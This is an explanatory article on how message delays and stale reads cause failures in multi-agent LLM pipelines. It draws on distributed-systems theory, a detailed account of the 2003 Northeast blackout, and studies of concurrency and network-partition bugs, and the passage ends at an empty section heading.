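# Message delays and stale information as causes of failure in multi-agent AI pipelines

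## Why messages arrive late and information goes stale

An AI agent is a program that uses a large language model (LLM) to decide which tools to call and which messages to send. A pipeline is a group of agents that use one another's outputs. In some pipelines the agents work in sequence, so one gathers requirements, the next writes the code, and another tests it. In others they work in parallel, for example when four coding agents edit one repository at the same time. The agents usually have some shared state, meaning files, records or live systems that more than one of them can read or change. They also tend to work asynchronously, meaning each sends its messages and continues without waiting for the others to take their turns.

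Asynchronous work saves time, but it lets one agent change information that another has read and not yet acted on. Stale information looks exactly like current information, because it was correct when the agent read it and only a later change made it outdated.

In *Position*, Yang, Li and colleagues (2026) give an example in which agent A reads a file of helper functions, including one named f_A, and then spends a long while writing a second file that calls it. Meanwhile, agent B tidies the helper file and renames the function func_A. Each agent has done its own job properly, but the program fails when it is run. Yang and colleagues argue that many failures usually blamed on bad communication between agents have this structure. They cite a catalog of multi-agent failures in which "inter-agent misalignment" accounts for 36.9%, and they interpret this category as the result of stale reads and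 inconsistent state. But the label is broad, and agents can misunderstand each other even when their information is current, so the share due to timing alone is probably a good deal smaller.

Late messages and stale information were problems long before LLMs. Mieczkowski, Collins and colleagues (2026), in *Language Model Teams as Distributed Systems*, point out that a team of agents resembles a network of computers in that each member works from its own local information, there is no common clock, and members learn about each other only through messages. Most of the theory below comes from people who built databases and networks from the 1970s through the 1990s.

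### Network, queue and thinking time

A slow network can make a message late. Between two healthy data centers, the delay is some tens of milliseconds. When a link is overloaded or drops packets, the software has to resend them, and the delay can grow to seconds or more.

A message can also arrive promptly and then wait in a queue. An LLM agent typically checks its mailbox between steps, so a correction that arrives just after the agent starts a four-minute step waits four minutes, even if the sender has a delivery receipt. *Multi-Agent Systems Have a Distributed Systems Problem* (Meiklejohn, 2026) also cites rate limits and timeouts at the model provider, which can temporarily cut an agent off from other agents even though nothing has crashed.

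The remaining source of delay is the agent's own reasoning time, during which information it has already read gets older. According to Yang and colleagues, the model reasons for seconds to minutes, while the tool call that follows takes milliseconds. If a correction spends 50 milliseconds on the network and 90 seconds in the mailbox, and the agent then reasons for two minutes before acting, it acts on information three and a half minutes old, and a network twice as fast would reduce that by only 25 milliseconds.

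An agent can miss changes around it because it works from its context window, the text that the model processes at each step. When an agent opens a file, the tool pastes a copy of the contents into that text, and later changes to the file do not update the copy. Yang and colleagues build their formal model on this distinction between the environment and the context. Any agent can alter the shared environment, including another agent's mailbox, but only the agent itself can directly alter its own context. A value in the context therefore stays the same until the agent rereads the source or reads a message about the change. Even then, the old value usually remains earlier in the context. Meiklejohn saw context windows fill with stale information because nobody had told the agent about the changes.

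### The lost update

Stale information is especially harmful when an agent writes back a value it calculated from an old read. Database researchers call the result a lost update. *A Critique of ANSI SQL Isolation Levels* (Berenson, Bernstein and colleagues, 1995) defines it with a short numerical example that is easy to adapt to agents. A record gives the stock in a warehouse as 100 units. Agent A has to add a delivery of 30 units, and agent B has to add a delivery of 20.

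| Time (min:sec) | Agent A | Agent B | Record |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0:00 | reads 100, begins checking the delivery papers | | 100 |
| 0:05 | | reads 100 | 100 |
| 0:15 | | writes 100 + 20 | 120 |
| 2:00 | writes 100 + 30 | | 130 |

The warehouse now holds 150 units and the record shows 130. If either agent had finished before the other began, the record would show 150. The lost update is therefore a race condition, a fault in which the result depends on which of several overlapping actions finishes first. No step raises an error, so the discrepancy shows only when somebody counts the stock. *Serializable Snapshot Isolation in PostgreSQL* (2012) gives lost updates as an example of the silent data corruption that makes such anomalies hard to deal with. PostgreSQL, a widely used database, ran by default at its weakest protection level, READ COMMITTED, and Berenson and colleagues had shown that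 this level allows the sequence in the table.

Meiklejohn had the same problem with files. Two instances of the coding agent Claude Code each wrote a database migration, a script that alters a database's structure, and numbered it 267. The scripts had the same filename but different contents, and the second overwrote the first without a warning.

The lost update belongs to a wider family of faults that occur in the check-to-act gap, the time between checking a condition and acting on it. These faults can occur even when no program overwrites another's work. Berenson and colleagues describe a schedule whose tasks may not exceed eight hours in total. Two programs each read the list, find seven hours of tasks, and add a one-hour task, bringing the total to nine. Each program obeyed the rule according to the list it had read. A safeguard that only looks for two writes to the same entry would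 miss this error because the programs added different entries.

### How fast information ages

A simple model shows how much the thinking time matters. Suppose that the shared state changes at random, at an average rate r, and that an agent read it a time t ago. The chance that the agent's copy is stale is

P(stale) = 1 − exp(−rt)

Cho and Garcia-Molina, in *Synchronizing a database to Improve Freshness*, derive the probability that a stored copy is out of date for search engines, whose copies of web pages go stale in the same way. In any brief moment, the chance that the source does not change is slightly below one. Multiplying those chances over all the moments since the read gives exp(−rt), the probability that the copy is still good, where r is the rate of change and t is the time since the read. The probability that the copy is stale is therefore 1 − exp(−rt).

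If a record changes every 20 minutes on average, r is 1/1,200 per second. An ordinary database operation that reads the record and writes it back within 10 milliseconds has a 0.0008% chance of working from a stale value. For an agent that takes two minutes between reading and writing the same record, rt is 0.1 and the chance is 9.5%. If the agent's decision depends on ten such records, each changing independently, the chance that at least one is stale is 63%.

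Cho and Garcia-Molina also give the average freshness of a copy refreshed at a fixed interval I, which is (1 − exp(−rI)) / (rI). For the same record, rereading it about every nine minutes keeps the copy correct 80% of the time. Reaching 95% requires a read every two minutes, and 99% requires one every 24 seconds, which an agent that spends two minutes on a single reasoning step cannot do.

The model assumes that the copy was correct at the start and that changes arrive independently at a constant rate. Cho and Garcia-Molina checked the random-change assumption against data from 270 websites over more than four months and found that it described real pages well. It fits agents on a shared job less well, because they tend to change the same files during the same busy hours. A file with 72 changes a day changes every 20 minutes on average. If all 72 fall within a two-hour burst of work, the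 average gap during the burst is 100 seconds, and an agent that thinks for two minutes in the middle of it has about a 70% chance of finishing with a stale copy. Outside the burst the chance is zero, so the daily average understates the risk during the burst and overstates it the rest of the day. The formula also counts every change alike, even a corrected typo in a comment. It gives the probability of acting on old information, and the probability of harm is lower by an amount that depends on the task.

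### Ordering events without a common clock

An agent that holds two contradictory messages must determine which one supersedes the other, and the order in which they arrived is not a reliable way to tell. Leslie Lamport's 1978 paper *Time, Clocks, and the Ordering of Events in a Distributed System* gives an example with one scheduler and two clients. The first client sends a request to the scheduler and then a message to the second client. After receiving that message, the second client sends its own request, which can still reach the scheduler first. Wall-clock timestamps help only as far as the clocks agree, and clocks on separate machines drift apart.

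Lamport defined "before" without reference to time of day. One event happened before another if both took place in the same process in that order, if the first was the sending of a message and the second its receipt, or if a chain of such links leads from the first to the second. If no chain connects two events in either direction, they are concurrent, and neither can have influenced the other. In a later commentary on *Time, Clocks and the Ordering of Events in a Distributed System* (1978), Lamport traces the idea to special relativity, in which observers can disagree about which of two distant events came first, and to a note by Paul Johnson and Bob Thomas on keeping duplicate databases consistent.

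To apply the definition, each process keeps a counter, advances it between its own events, and attaches the current value to every message. A process that receives a message moves its own counter past the number on it. An event that happened before another then always has the lower number, but a lower number does not prove that one event happened before the other. If a planning agent sends out a plan numbered 7 and gets back work stamped 5, the agent that did the work cannot have taken that plan into account. If the work is stamped 9, the agent may have taken the plan into account, or other events may have advanced its counter.

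Version vectors remove this ambiguity by keeping one counter per writer. Say a file starts at (0, 0). Agent A's edit makes it (1, 0), and agent B's separate edit of the original makes it (0, 1). Each version is ahead on one counter and behind on the other, which shows that neither agent had seen the other's edit and that the two versions need to be merged. Meiklejohn notes that distributed databases such as Riak adopted version vectors long ago, and that popular agent frameworks have nothing comparable for the files and documents their agents share.

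One version number is enough to catch stale writes to a single record in a single store. The agent reads the value together with its version number and sends that number back when it writes. The store accepts this conditional write only if the version has not changed since the read. Agent B's write of 120 succeeds and raises the warehouse record from version 1 to version 2. When Agent A then tries to write 130 based on version 1, the store rejects the write, so Agent A reads the record again and calculates 150. Berenson and colleagues describe a similar rule, "first-committer-wins", in which the database aborts a transaction if another one has written the same data since it started.

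The store compares and writes in one indivisible step, which removes the gap between checking and acting for that record. A separate freshness check just before acting, to see whether the information is still current, only narrows the gap. If agent A rereads the record one second before writing, the remaining risk under the model above is 0.08%, down from 9.5% but still about a hundred times the risk for the 10-millisecond program.

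When a conditional write fails, agent A loses some or all of its two minutes of reasoning, and Berenson and colleagues warned that a long transaction competing with many short ones will probably be rejected repeatedly. Locking the record instead would make everyone else wait while agent A reasons. Versions and counters also can't account for communication outside the system. In Lamport's example, a person issues a request on one computer and then telephones a friend in another city, who issues a second request there. The second request can receive the lower number because no message inside the system connected the two. The same problem arises when a user tells one agent in a chat window what another agent has just done.

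### What silence and acknowledgements can establish

Suppose agent A asks agent B for a test result and gets no reply. B may have crashed, or it may still be working. The request may be waiting in B's mailbox, or the reply may be on its way. A timeout is how long A waits before treating the missing reply as a failure. That treatment is a guess, because A can't tell these cases apart.

In *Impossibility of Distributed Consensus with One Faulty Process* (1985), Fischer, Lynch and Paterson proved that if even one process may stop without notice, no protocol can guarantee that the rest will ever agree on a yes or no. They assumed a network that delivers every message intact and exactly once, though possibly very late and out of order. They put no limit on how slowly a process may run and allowed no synchronized clocks, so no process can tell whether another has stopped or is merely slow. There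 is always a starting position from which both answers are possible, and always some order of delivery that keeps both possible after the next step, so the decision can be postponed forever. In their model, a process that checks for messages may get nothing back even when one is on its way. The same applies to agents, so an empty mailbox is no evidence that nobody has sent a correction.

Fischer and colleagues noted that such problems remain solvable in practice, given realistic assumptions about timing or a weaker requirement, such as reaching a decision with probability one. A timeout is one such timing assumption, for example that any healthy partner answers within 30 seconds. This is easy to defend for a database server that normally answers in milliseconds, but an LLM agent may need five seconds for one request and four minutes for the next. If the timeout is short, healthy agents will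 be treated as dead, and if it is long, a dead agent can hold up every agent that depends on it. Treating a healthy agent as dead can be the more harmful mistake, because the job is done twice if agent A reassigns it from agent B to agent C and B then finishes after all.

Acknowledgements, which are replies confirming that a message arrived, cannot remove all uncertainty between two parties when messages can be lost. The two generals problem shows why. *Knowledge and Common Knowledge in a Distributed Environment* (Halpern and Moses, 1990) credits the story to Jim Gray's *Notes on Data Base Operating Systems* (1978). Two divisions of an army are camped on opposite hills with the enemy in the valley between them. They will win if they attack together, but a division that attacks alone will lose. They can communicate only by a messenger, whom the enemy may capture. General A sends word to attack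 at dawn but will not attack without knowing that the message arrived, so General B sends an acknowledgement. B knows that A is waiting for it and will not attack without knowing that it arrived, so A must acknowledge it in turn. Each reply needs another reply, so the generals never reach certainty, even if the messenger gets through every time.

The proof starts from the assumption that some number of delivered messages is just enough to guarantee a joint attack. Whoever sends the last message attacks without knowing whether it arrived. Since the generals only attack together, the other general must attack even if that message is lost. The last message was therefore unnecessary, and one fewer would have been enough. Repeating the argument reduces the number to zero, but with no messages General B has never heard of the plan. Halpern and Moses explain this in terms of layers of knowledge.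 The first message lets B know of the plan, the reply lets A know that B knows, and each further delivery adds at most one layer, but a guaranteed joint attack would need infinitely many.

This rules out guaranteed simultaneous action over an unreliable channel, but many handovers in a pipeline don't need it. They only need agent A to know that agent B received the request, which A learns from a single acknowledgement. Redundancy also helps. If one messenger in a hundred goes missing, independently of the others, three messengers with the same order all go missing once in a million attempts. Halpern and Moses also describe weaker forms of coordination that real systems can attain, such as everyone acting eventually or within a fixed time of one another.

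With LLM agents, it can also be unclear whether an acknowledgement means that the agent received the message, understood it, or acted on it. Network protocols define this in advance, but agents write to each other in ordinary language, so "Got it" could mean any of the three. Mieczkowski and colleagues identify this use of ordinary language as a point where the comparison with computer networks no longer holds.

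### Why repeating a request must be harmless

A sender that gets no acknowledgement has no way to distinguish a lost request from a lost reply. Resending is right if the request was lost, but if only the reply was lost, it may repeat an action that was already carried out, such as paying an invoice. Engineers therefore try to make requests idempotent, meaning that carrying one out twice has the same effect as carrying it out once.

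Systems usually handle repeated requests by giving each request a unique identifier. The receiver keeps a list of the identifiers it has dealt with and answers a repeat with the earlier result. The idea goes back at least to *The Transaction Concept* (Gray, 1981), which defines a transaction as a change that happens completely or not at all and whose effects survive failures. For physical actions, which can't be rolled back, Gray has the device record that it has done the job and ignore any command to do it again.

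In the warehouse example, making an instruction idempotent can make it more vulnerable to stale information. "Set the stock to 120" is safe to repeat immediately, but it can overwrite another agent's update if it was based on an old count. "Add 20" avoids this problem because the store applies it to the current count, but repeating it adds 20 units that do not exist. Even "set the stock to 120" is unsafe to repeat after a delay. If a duplicate arrives after the record has correctly reached 150, it erases agent A's delivery. A request that must survive both repetition and delay needs an identifier so that the store can detect duplicates, and also a version number if it sets a value outright.

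A conventional program that retries a request normally sends the same bytes again, but an LLM agent may rewrite the request with different wording and a new identifier. The receiver then cannot tell that both requests are for the same job. It is safer for the ordinary code around the model to create the identifier once, when the job begins, and attach it to every attempt.

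## The 2003 blackout: control rooms working from frozen data

On August 14, 2003, a power failure that began in northern Ohio spread across eight US states and Ontario and cut off about 50 million people. Parts of the United States had no power for four days, and estimates of the cost there run from $4 billion to $10 billion. The U.S.-Canada Power System Outage Task Force's *Final Report on the August 14, 2003 Blackout* (2004) reconstructs the afternoon from computer logs and telephone transcripts. At 15:05 the grid could still have survived any one of more than 800 possible failures. By 16:06 nobody could have stopped the collapse. For most of that hour, the operators closest to the trouble thought their system was fine.

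Four organizations each had some of the information about the grid. FirstEnergy, a utility based in Akron, ran the high-voltage lines around Cleveland and Akron. American Electric Power (AEP) ran a neighboring grid and shared some lines with FirstEnergy. Each utility had a reliability coordinator, an organization that watches a whole region and warns utilities of dangers they may not see. The Midwest Independent System Operator (MISO) did this for FirstEnergy, and PJM did it for AEP.

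| Time | What happened | Who knew |
|---|---|---|
| 12:15 | MISO's computer model of the grid stops giving usable results | MISO's engineers |
| 14:14 | FirstEnergy's alarm program stops | Nobody |
| 14:54 | The second of two FirstEnergy servers fails | FirstEnergy's computer staff |
| 15:05 | The Harding–Chamberlin line touches a tree and shuts off | Nobody at FirstEnergy or MISO |
| 15:32 | The Hanna–Juniper line touches a tree and shuts off | A tree-trimming crew nearby |
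| 15:41 | The Star–South Canton line shuts off for good after repeated tree contacts | AEP, which calls FirstEnergy at 15:45 |
| 15:42 | A FirstEnergy operator reports that the screens are not updating | FirstEnergy's computer staff and some operators |
| 16:04 | MISO's model is running normally again | MISO's engineers |
| 16:06 | The Sammis–Star line shuts off and the collapse spreads beyond Ohio | Everyone, within minutes |

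### An alarm program stuck in a loop

FirstEnergy's operators supervised the grid through XA/21, an energy management system made by GE. It gathered readings from substations, and its alarm program alerted the operators when a line shut off or a voltage left its permitted range. The last valid alarm arrived at 14:14. In The Register's *Tracking the Blackout bug* (2004), Mike Unum of GE Energy attributes the failure to a coding error that let two processes write to the same data structure at once. The damaged data sent the alarm program into an infinite loop. This race condition had a window of milliseconds, and GE's engineers took about eight weeks to find it. To reproduce it, they had to slow the software with added delays while feeding it alarms. This is a form of fault injection, in which testers delay, drop or alter messages to see what happens.

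Unum said the software had run for more than three million hours without triggering the bug, and he doubted that more testing would have found it. He was probably right about ordinary testing. The injected delays did expose the bug, but by then the engineers knew which program had failed.

New readings piled up behind the stuck program. At 14:41 its server failed, and the system moved everything on it to a standby server, as designed. The alarm program was still stuck after the move, and the standby server failed 13 minutes later. Both servers automatically paged FirstEnergy's computer staff, who began working on the problem without telling the operators. At 15:08 they restarted the first server, saw from its diagnostics that every expected process was running, and considered the problem solved. The alarm program was running but still producing no alarms, which the staff would have learned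 if they had asked an operator.

While both servers were down, the pens on the control room's paper charts kept drawing the last valid reading as a flat line. Screens that normally refreshed within three seconds could take up to 59 seconds. Most of the system still worked, and it kept collecting correct readings and sending them to MISO and AEP, so outsiders had live data on FirstEnergy's grid while its own operators had an outdated picture. The operators did have access to accurate information, as GE Energy (2004) argued when it rejected blame for the blackout, but without alarms they would have had to look through many separate displays, and FirstEnergy had no wall map showing which lines were out.

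### Silence that looked like good news

For almost an hour and a half, FirstEnergy's operators took the lack of alarms to mean that the grid was healthy. An alarm log stays empty both when nothing is wrong and when the alarm program has stopped working. The program had failed silently, meaning that the operators saw no error. An agent that has sent a request can at least set a timeout for the reply, but the operators had made no request, so no overdue reply could alert them to the failure.

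The long gap without alarms was itself a clue that the alarm system had failed. NERC's *August 14, 2003, Blackout*, a technical analysis by the industry body that wrote the grid's operating rules, notes that scores of routine alarms would have printed over the same period on a typical day. If "scores" means 40 in 90 minutes, an alarm arrives every 2.25 minutes on average. With random arrivals, the chance of 15 minutes passing without one is exp(−15/2.25), or about 0.13%. Real alarms come in bursts, which makes long gaps more common, but an hour without any should still have looked strange on a hot afternoon with sagging voltages.

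FirstEnergy staff were also familiar with alarm trouble, and one employee told investigators that the failure was not a surprise. An operator's log has a 14:14 entry about the loss of alarms, but the investigators could not establish whether the operator wrote it then or later.

### A regional model with the wrong lines in it

MISO was responsible for catching what FirstEnergy missed. Its main tool was a state estimator, a program that fits measurements to a model of the network to estimate voltages and power flows throughout it. A second program then simulates the outage of each important line or generator and lists the outages that would overload other equipment. Both programs need a model that correctly shows which lines are in service.

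At 12:15 the state estimator gave an unusable result because its model included a line that was out of service. An engineer switched off the timer that ran the estimator every five minutes and corrected the model, but forgot to switch the timer back on before going to lunch. By the time colleagues noticed at about 14:40, a second line, Stuart–Atlanta in southern Ohio, had failed, and the model still showed it in service.

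According to the Task Force's computer timeline, the engineer identified this line at 15:08, removed it from the model and got a valid result. The engineer then checked with MISO's control room operators, who consulted their outage schedule and said the line was in service. With the line back in the model, the program failed again. MISO called PJM at about 15:30 and learned that the line had been out since 14:02. The engineer had correctly inferred the outage from the measurements, but for some 20 minutes the model was wrong because the operators had relied on an outdated schedule.

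MISO also had a simpler tool for watching key lines that took its list of outages from a shared database, which some owners updated only once a day. NERC found that with live data this tool would have revealed the danger to FirstEnergy's grid by 15:10, 22 minutes before a second FirstEnergy line failed. MISO instead called FirstEnergy at 15:36, four minutes after the Hanna–Juniper line had failed, to warn that losing that line would cause an overload.

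### Telephone warnings that nobody had to resolve

FirstEnergy's operators received plenty of warnings by telephone. At 14:32 AEP called to say that the Star–South Canton line had shut off at 14:27 and switched itself back on. FirstEnergy had no record of this, and its staff discussed it at 14:51 and dropped the matter for lack of evidence. Finding out why FirstEnergy's log lacked an event that AEP had recorded at the other end of the same line would have exposed the failed alarm program about half an hour before the Harding–Chamberlin line failed. Checking the line's status would not have helped, because the line was back in service.

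AEP called again at 15:19, and FirstEnergy's operator replied that they had no alarms and saw no problem. A minute later AEP, now also misled by FirstEnergy's missing alarms, decided to treat its own reading as a "fluke", even though a technician at its substation had verified the event.

After 15:35 the calls became more urgent. The Perry nuclear plant reported voltage trouble three times in about ten minutes, the last time warning that it was close to shutting down. The tree-trimming crew reported seeing a line hit a tree but named the wrong line, and FirstEnergy's operator could see power flowing on the one they named. At 15:41 one operator thought the fault might be "somebody else's problem". Each caller knew of a few symptoms, and the operators rarely shared what they heard with one another. They kept separate handwritten logs, and the operator responsible for voltage sat across the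 hall from the rest.

The Associated Press (2003) quotes an exchange from that hour in which MISO's Don Hunter complained that he had called about ten minutes earlier and had assumed FirstEnergy was finding out what was wrong. FirstEnergy's Jerry Snickey answered that they were trying, but their computer was not cooperating. Hunter had taken FirstEnergy's receipt of his question to mean that somebody there was resolving it.

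Some of the disagreements came from conflicting limits rather than stale data. At 15:56 PJM told FirstEnergy that the Sammis–Star line was above its emergency limit, and FirstEnergy could not confirm it. FirstEnergy rated the line at 1,310 megavolt-amperes, a measure of electrical load, while PJM, MISO and AEP used an emergency limit of 1,076. A load of 1,200 would have been an emergency for PJM and acceptable for FirstEnergy, even if both had read the same live figure.

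The Task Force lists as violations FirstEnergy's failure to tell its neighbors about an emergency and MISO's failure to warn other coordinators of potential problems. But operators can follow such notification rules only after they recognize a problem. PJM and MISO had no joint procedure for responding when one saw a danger in the other's area, and the rules gave operators little guidance on what to do when they did not understand the state of the grid. Ohio's governor, Bob Taft, told a congressional hearing that a system relying on "courtesy calls" was outdated.

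### What a heartbeat or a duty to escalate would have changed

A heartbeat is a message sent at regular intervals to show that a program is still working. If operators expect one every minute and none arrives for a few minutes, they can infer that something has failed or become very slow, and either is a reason to check the raw readings. FirstEnergy did not monitor its alarm program this way.

A heartbeat from the server could have missed the failure, continuing until 14:41 because the server was still up while the alarm program looped, and resuming after the restart at 15:08. A better test would send a harmless dummy event through the alarm program every minute and check that an alarm reached the operators' screens. With a warning after three misses, the operators would have known about the fault by about 14:18, which was 47 minutes before the Harding–Chamberlin line failed and 84 minutes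 before an operator reported the fault. The warning would also have to go to the operators themselves, since the automatic pages about the servers went to the computer staff, who did not pass the news on.

Escalation means stopping to ask a person or a supervisor instead of acting on doubtful information. It would have helped that afternoon only if operators had been required to escalate as soon as they saw a contradiction, before anyone was sure of an emergency. Under such a rule, the two companies would have kept AEP's 14:32 call open until they had explained the missing log entry, and a supervisor would have taken over if they could not. The drawback is that operators spend time on false leads, because some contradictory readings are flukes.

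Neither measure would have kept the lines from touching the trees. The Harding–Chamberlin line was carrying only 44% of its rated load when it failed, and the Task Force blames overgrown trees for the loss of all three lines. After Harding–Chamberlin failed, the rules gave FirstEnergy 30 minutes to return the grid to a state in which it could survive another loss, but the Hanna–Juniper line failed after 26 minutes.

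The Task Force concluded that cutting off 1,500 megawatts of demand around Cleveland and Akron, about an eighth of FirstEnergy's load, would have averted the blackout if it had happened before the Sammis–Star line failed. FirstEnergy had no automatic way to do this, could operate few of the necessary breakers remotely, and did not try to do it by hand. At about 15:45 the shift supervisor told a manager that they seemed to be losing the system, but FirstEnergy neither declared an emergency nor cut any load in the 20 minutes before the line failed. Its operators had no simulator training for emergencies, and the company had not done the planning studies that would have shown how vulnerable the Cleveland area was to voltage collapse.

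NERC treats both the undetected alarm failure and the trees as necessary causes, so removing either could have prevented the blackout. The case is stronger for the trees. If the operators had known about the alarm failure earlier, they would have had about an hour to respond to the first lost line, but their inaction after 15:45 makes it doubtful they would have cut off customers in time.

### What the Task Force recommended

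Several of the Task Force's 46 recommendations deal with undetected computer failures. It wanted utilities to monitor their control computers for faults and to set procedures for computer staff and operators to tell each other about them. It said FirstEnergy's computer staff should not change the effectiveness of monitoring tools without the operators' knowledge and consent. It also wanted minimum standards for control rooms to cover electronic map boards, or an equivalent, with data feeds independent of the main system. Unlike a heartbeat, such a display shows which line is out, even when the alarms have failed.

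The Task Force proposed replacing one-to-one calls between companies with standing hotlines that would give all the key parties the same information. It asked for shared definitions of normal, alert and emergency conditions, with stated responsibilities for each. An alert state would let staff act on worrying reports before anyone had proved an emergency. The Task Force also wanted companies to report unplanned outages on critical lines faster, and suggested a limit of 15 minutes or less. Reporting within that limit would have corrected MISO's model more than an hour sooner, but it would have been too slow for the end of the afternoon, when the Hanna–Juniper and Star–South Canton lines failed less than ten minutes apart.

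Other recommendations addressed causes that better information would not have fixed. They included enforceable standards for clearing trees and legal protection for operators who cut off customers under approved guidelines. The Task Force also endorsed NERC's new requirements for at least five days of emergency training a year and for FirstEnergy to be able to shed 1,500 megawatts of load within ten minutes.

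The first recommendation was to make the reliability rules mandatory, with penalties, because NERC had no power to enforce them and the industry had repeated mistakes that inquiries into earlier blackouts had identified. Compliance became mandatory in June 2007, almost four years after the blackout, according to Bhatt and Myrda's *10th Anniversary of Great Northeast Blackout*.

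## Bug studies: how often one late message breaks a distributed program

The race condition in FirstEnergy's alarm program is only one example of a timing fault. To find out whether such faults follow a pattern, researchers have collected dozens of them from ordinary distributed software, which runs on many machines that coordinate by sending messages. Three of these collections cover messages that arrive in an unexpected order, network links that break, and programs that act on outdated copies of data. They contain bugs that users reported or researchers provoked, so they show how timing faults work but not how often they occur in operation.

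### A message that arrives in the wrong order

*TaxDC*, published by Leesatapornwongsa and three colleagues in 2016, classifies 104 distributed concurrency bugs, which appear only when events on different machines happen in a particular order. The bugs came from four widely used open-source systems: Hadoop MapReduce, which splits large calculations across many machines; the databases HBase and Cassandra; and ZooKeeper, which other systems use for locks and shared settings. The researchers started with an existing database of bug reports from 2011 to 2014, removed single-machine bugs and those without a clear description, and drew the 104 at random from the rest. For each bug, they wrote out the steps and identified the smallest set of events whose order was enough to trigger it.

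| What triggered the bug | Bugs | Share |
|---|---|---|
| A message arrived before or after an event that it should have followed or preceded | 46 | 44% |
| A message arrived in the middle of an operation that should have run without interruption | 21 | 20% |
| A machine or process failed or restarted at a bad moment | 33 | 32% |
| A badly timed message and a badly timed failure together | 4 | 4% |

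Badly timed messages alone triggered 67 of the bugs, or 64%, and all but one of these needed only a single such message. The exception, in Cassandra, needed three pairs of messages to arrive in the wrong order, and the researchers took a full day to understand it.

One of the MapReduce bugs involves three components. The resource manager hands out computing capacity, an application master supervises one job, and a node manager starts and stops tasks on one machine. The bug takes four steps:

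1. The resource manager sends the node manager a message to start a task.
2. Soon afterwards, the application master sends the same node manager a message to kill that task and free its capacity.
3. The kill message arrives first. The node manager has no such task, so it ignores the message.
4. The start message arrives, and the node manager starts a task that it should have killed.

Ignoring the kill message would have been right if the task had already finished, but the node manager could not tell a finished task from one that had not started. Lamport's 1978 example of a scheduler with two clients has the same structure. Leesatapornwongsa suspects that developers expect a message sent directly to arrive before one that goes through an intermediary, which is usually true but never guaranteed. The developers fixed the kill-message bug by having the node manager retry an early kill message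 just after the task starts.

In another MapReduce bug, a kill message causes a failure by arriving late, when a task is halfway through handing over its finished output. The task stops, but the storage system still has a record of the half-finished handover. When MapReduce runs the task again, the storage system rejects the output as a duplicate, and the job can never finish.

In 47% of the 104 bugs, the first thing to go wrong raised no error. For example, a component waited forever for a message, or two copies of the same data diverged. In 28% of cases, data was eventually lost, corrupted or left inconsistent, and most of the rest led to failed operations or machines that stopped working.

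Developers rarely fixed the message bugs by making machines wait for one another, which requires extra messages and complicates the code. Of 68 fixes for these bugs, only 4 added coordination between machines, and 19 changed the order of steps within one machine. Another 34 let the bad order happen and made it harmless by retrying, ignoring or accepting the message, without adding new logic. For example, MapReduce sometimes runs a backup copy of a slow task. An application master could cancel the backup just as the backup reported that it had finished, and the late report caused an error. After the fix, the application master ignored the late report.

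The sample probably makes timing bugs look simpler than they are. It includes only bugs that developers fixed and described clearly, and Leesatapornwongsa acknowledges that complicated bugs are less likely to meet that standard. A single badly timed event also rarely does harm in a system with no faults and little other activity. Of the bugs studied, 63% required a fault such as a crash or a timeout, and 80% involved several operations.

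### Testing every order of arrival

An ordinary test of the kill message passes whenever the start message arrives first, so it can pass hundreds of times before the bug appears. A distributed model checker controls the arrival order by intercepting every message between the machines and releasing them one at a time. It then restarts the system and tries another order, checking each time that the program still behaves correctly.

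Four messages in transit can arrive in 4 × 3 × 2 × 1 = 24 orders, and ten can arrive in more than 3.6 million. Model checkers reduce the work by skipping orders that must give the same result as one already checked. If two of the four messages are going to one machine and two to another, only the order at each machine matters, which leaves 2 × 2 = 4 orders to check.

Leesatapornwongsa's own tool, SAMC, goes further by using knowledge of how a program handles its messages to skip redundant tests. Suppose machines elect a leader by sending one another numbered votes, and each machine discards any vote lower than its own. If a machine with vote 4 is about to receive votes 1, 2 and 3, all six possible orders leave it unchanged, so testing one is enough. Someone has to write such rules for each protocol, and they hold only for code that handles the same message the same way every time, which an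 LLM agent may not do.

Crashes and restarts multiply the possibilities again. Earlier model checkers handled them poorly, even though most TaxDC bugs required at least one fault to trigger them.

### When a network link breaks

A network partition cuts some machines off from others while all of them keep running. Messages between the two sides stop arriving, and once the timeouts expire, each side treats the other as dead. Alquraan, Takruri and colleagues studied 136 failures caused by partitions in *An Analysis of Network-Partitioning Failures in Cloud Systems* (2018). The failures came from 25 systems, including databases, file systems and message queues. They took 88 from public bug trackers and 16 from reports by Jepsen, a testing project. They found the other 32 themselves with NEAT, a fault-injection tool that cuts chosen links during a test.

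They classed 80% of the failures as catastrophic, meaning the system crashed or broke one of its guarantees, for example by losing data. (Their counts for the individual systems add up to 104 of 136, or 76%.) In 90% of the failures, users got no error or warning, and in the rest the warning did not make clear what to do. In 21%, the damage remained after the network recovered.

The failures did not need unusual conditions. In 13% of them the partition alone was enough, and 83% needed at most three further events, mostly everyday ones such as reading or writing a record. Cutting off a single machine could cause 88% of the failures. Failures that needed several events needed them in a particular order, but Alquraan and colleagues point out that a busy system partitioned for hours will probably go through every order of such common events.

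In 29% of the failures the partition was partial: two groups of machines lost contact with each other while a third could still reach both. In MapReduce, the resource manager could lose contact with an application master while both could still reach the worker machines. The resource manager treated the application master as dead and started a replacement. The original finished the job and sent the user the result. The replacement then ran the job again and sent a second result.

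The search engine Elasticsearch could lose data after confirming that it had stored it. Suppose the link breaks between server 1, the leader, and server 2, while server 3 can still reach both. Server 2 gets no reply from the leader and calls an election. Server 3 votes for it despite still having contact with server 1, so there are now two leaders, both accepting and confirming new data. When the link recovers, server 2 steps down because server 1 has the lower ID number, and it replaces its own data with server 1's. Everything server 2 accepted while the link was down is lost, even though server 2 had stored it when it sent the confirmations.

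Alquraan and colleagues left out tickets that developers had marked as minor, so they had reason to expect severe failures. Still, partition failures seem to be worse than most. In an earlier study they cite, which covered high-priority failures of all kinds in five of the same systems, only 24% were catastrophic, even under a looser definition. Alquraan and colleagues also excluded any failure that a simple crash could cause, so their sample cannot be used to estimate what share of all failures begin with a partition. The networks they cite had partitions as often as once a week, but most partitions may do no harm.

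Developers had to redesign part of the system to fix 47% of the failures in the bug trackers. These redesigns took 205 days on average, compared with 81 days for fixing ordinary coding mistakes. Members of the same research group later found a similar pattern in partial partitions. *Understanding Partial Network Partitioning*, by Alfatafta, Alkhatib and colleagues, reports catastrophic and easily triggered failures in 12 systems. *Partial Network Partitioning*, by Alkhatib, Udayashankar and colleagues (2022), extends the work to 13 systems and attributes the failures mainly to design flaws. Some separate support comes from Dai, He and colleagues (2018), who found widespread timeout problems in 11 cloud server systems, including missing timeouts, misused timeouts and poor handling of expired timeouts.

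### Controllers that act on an old copy

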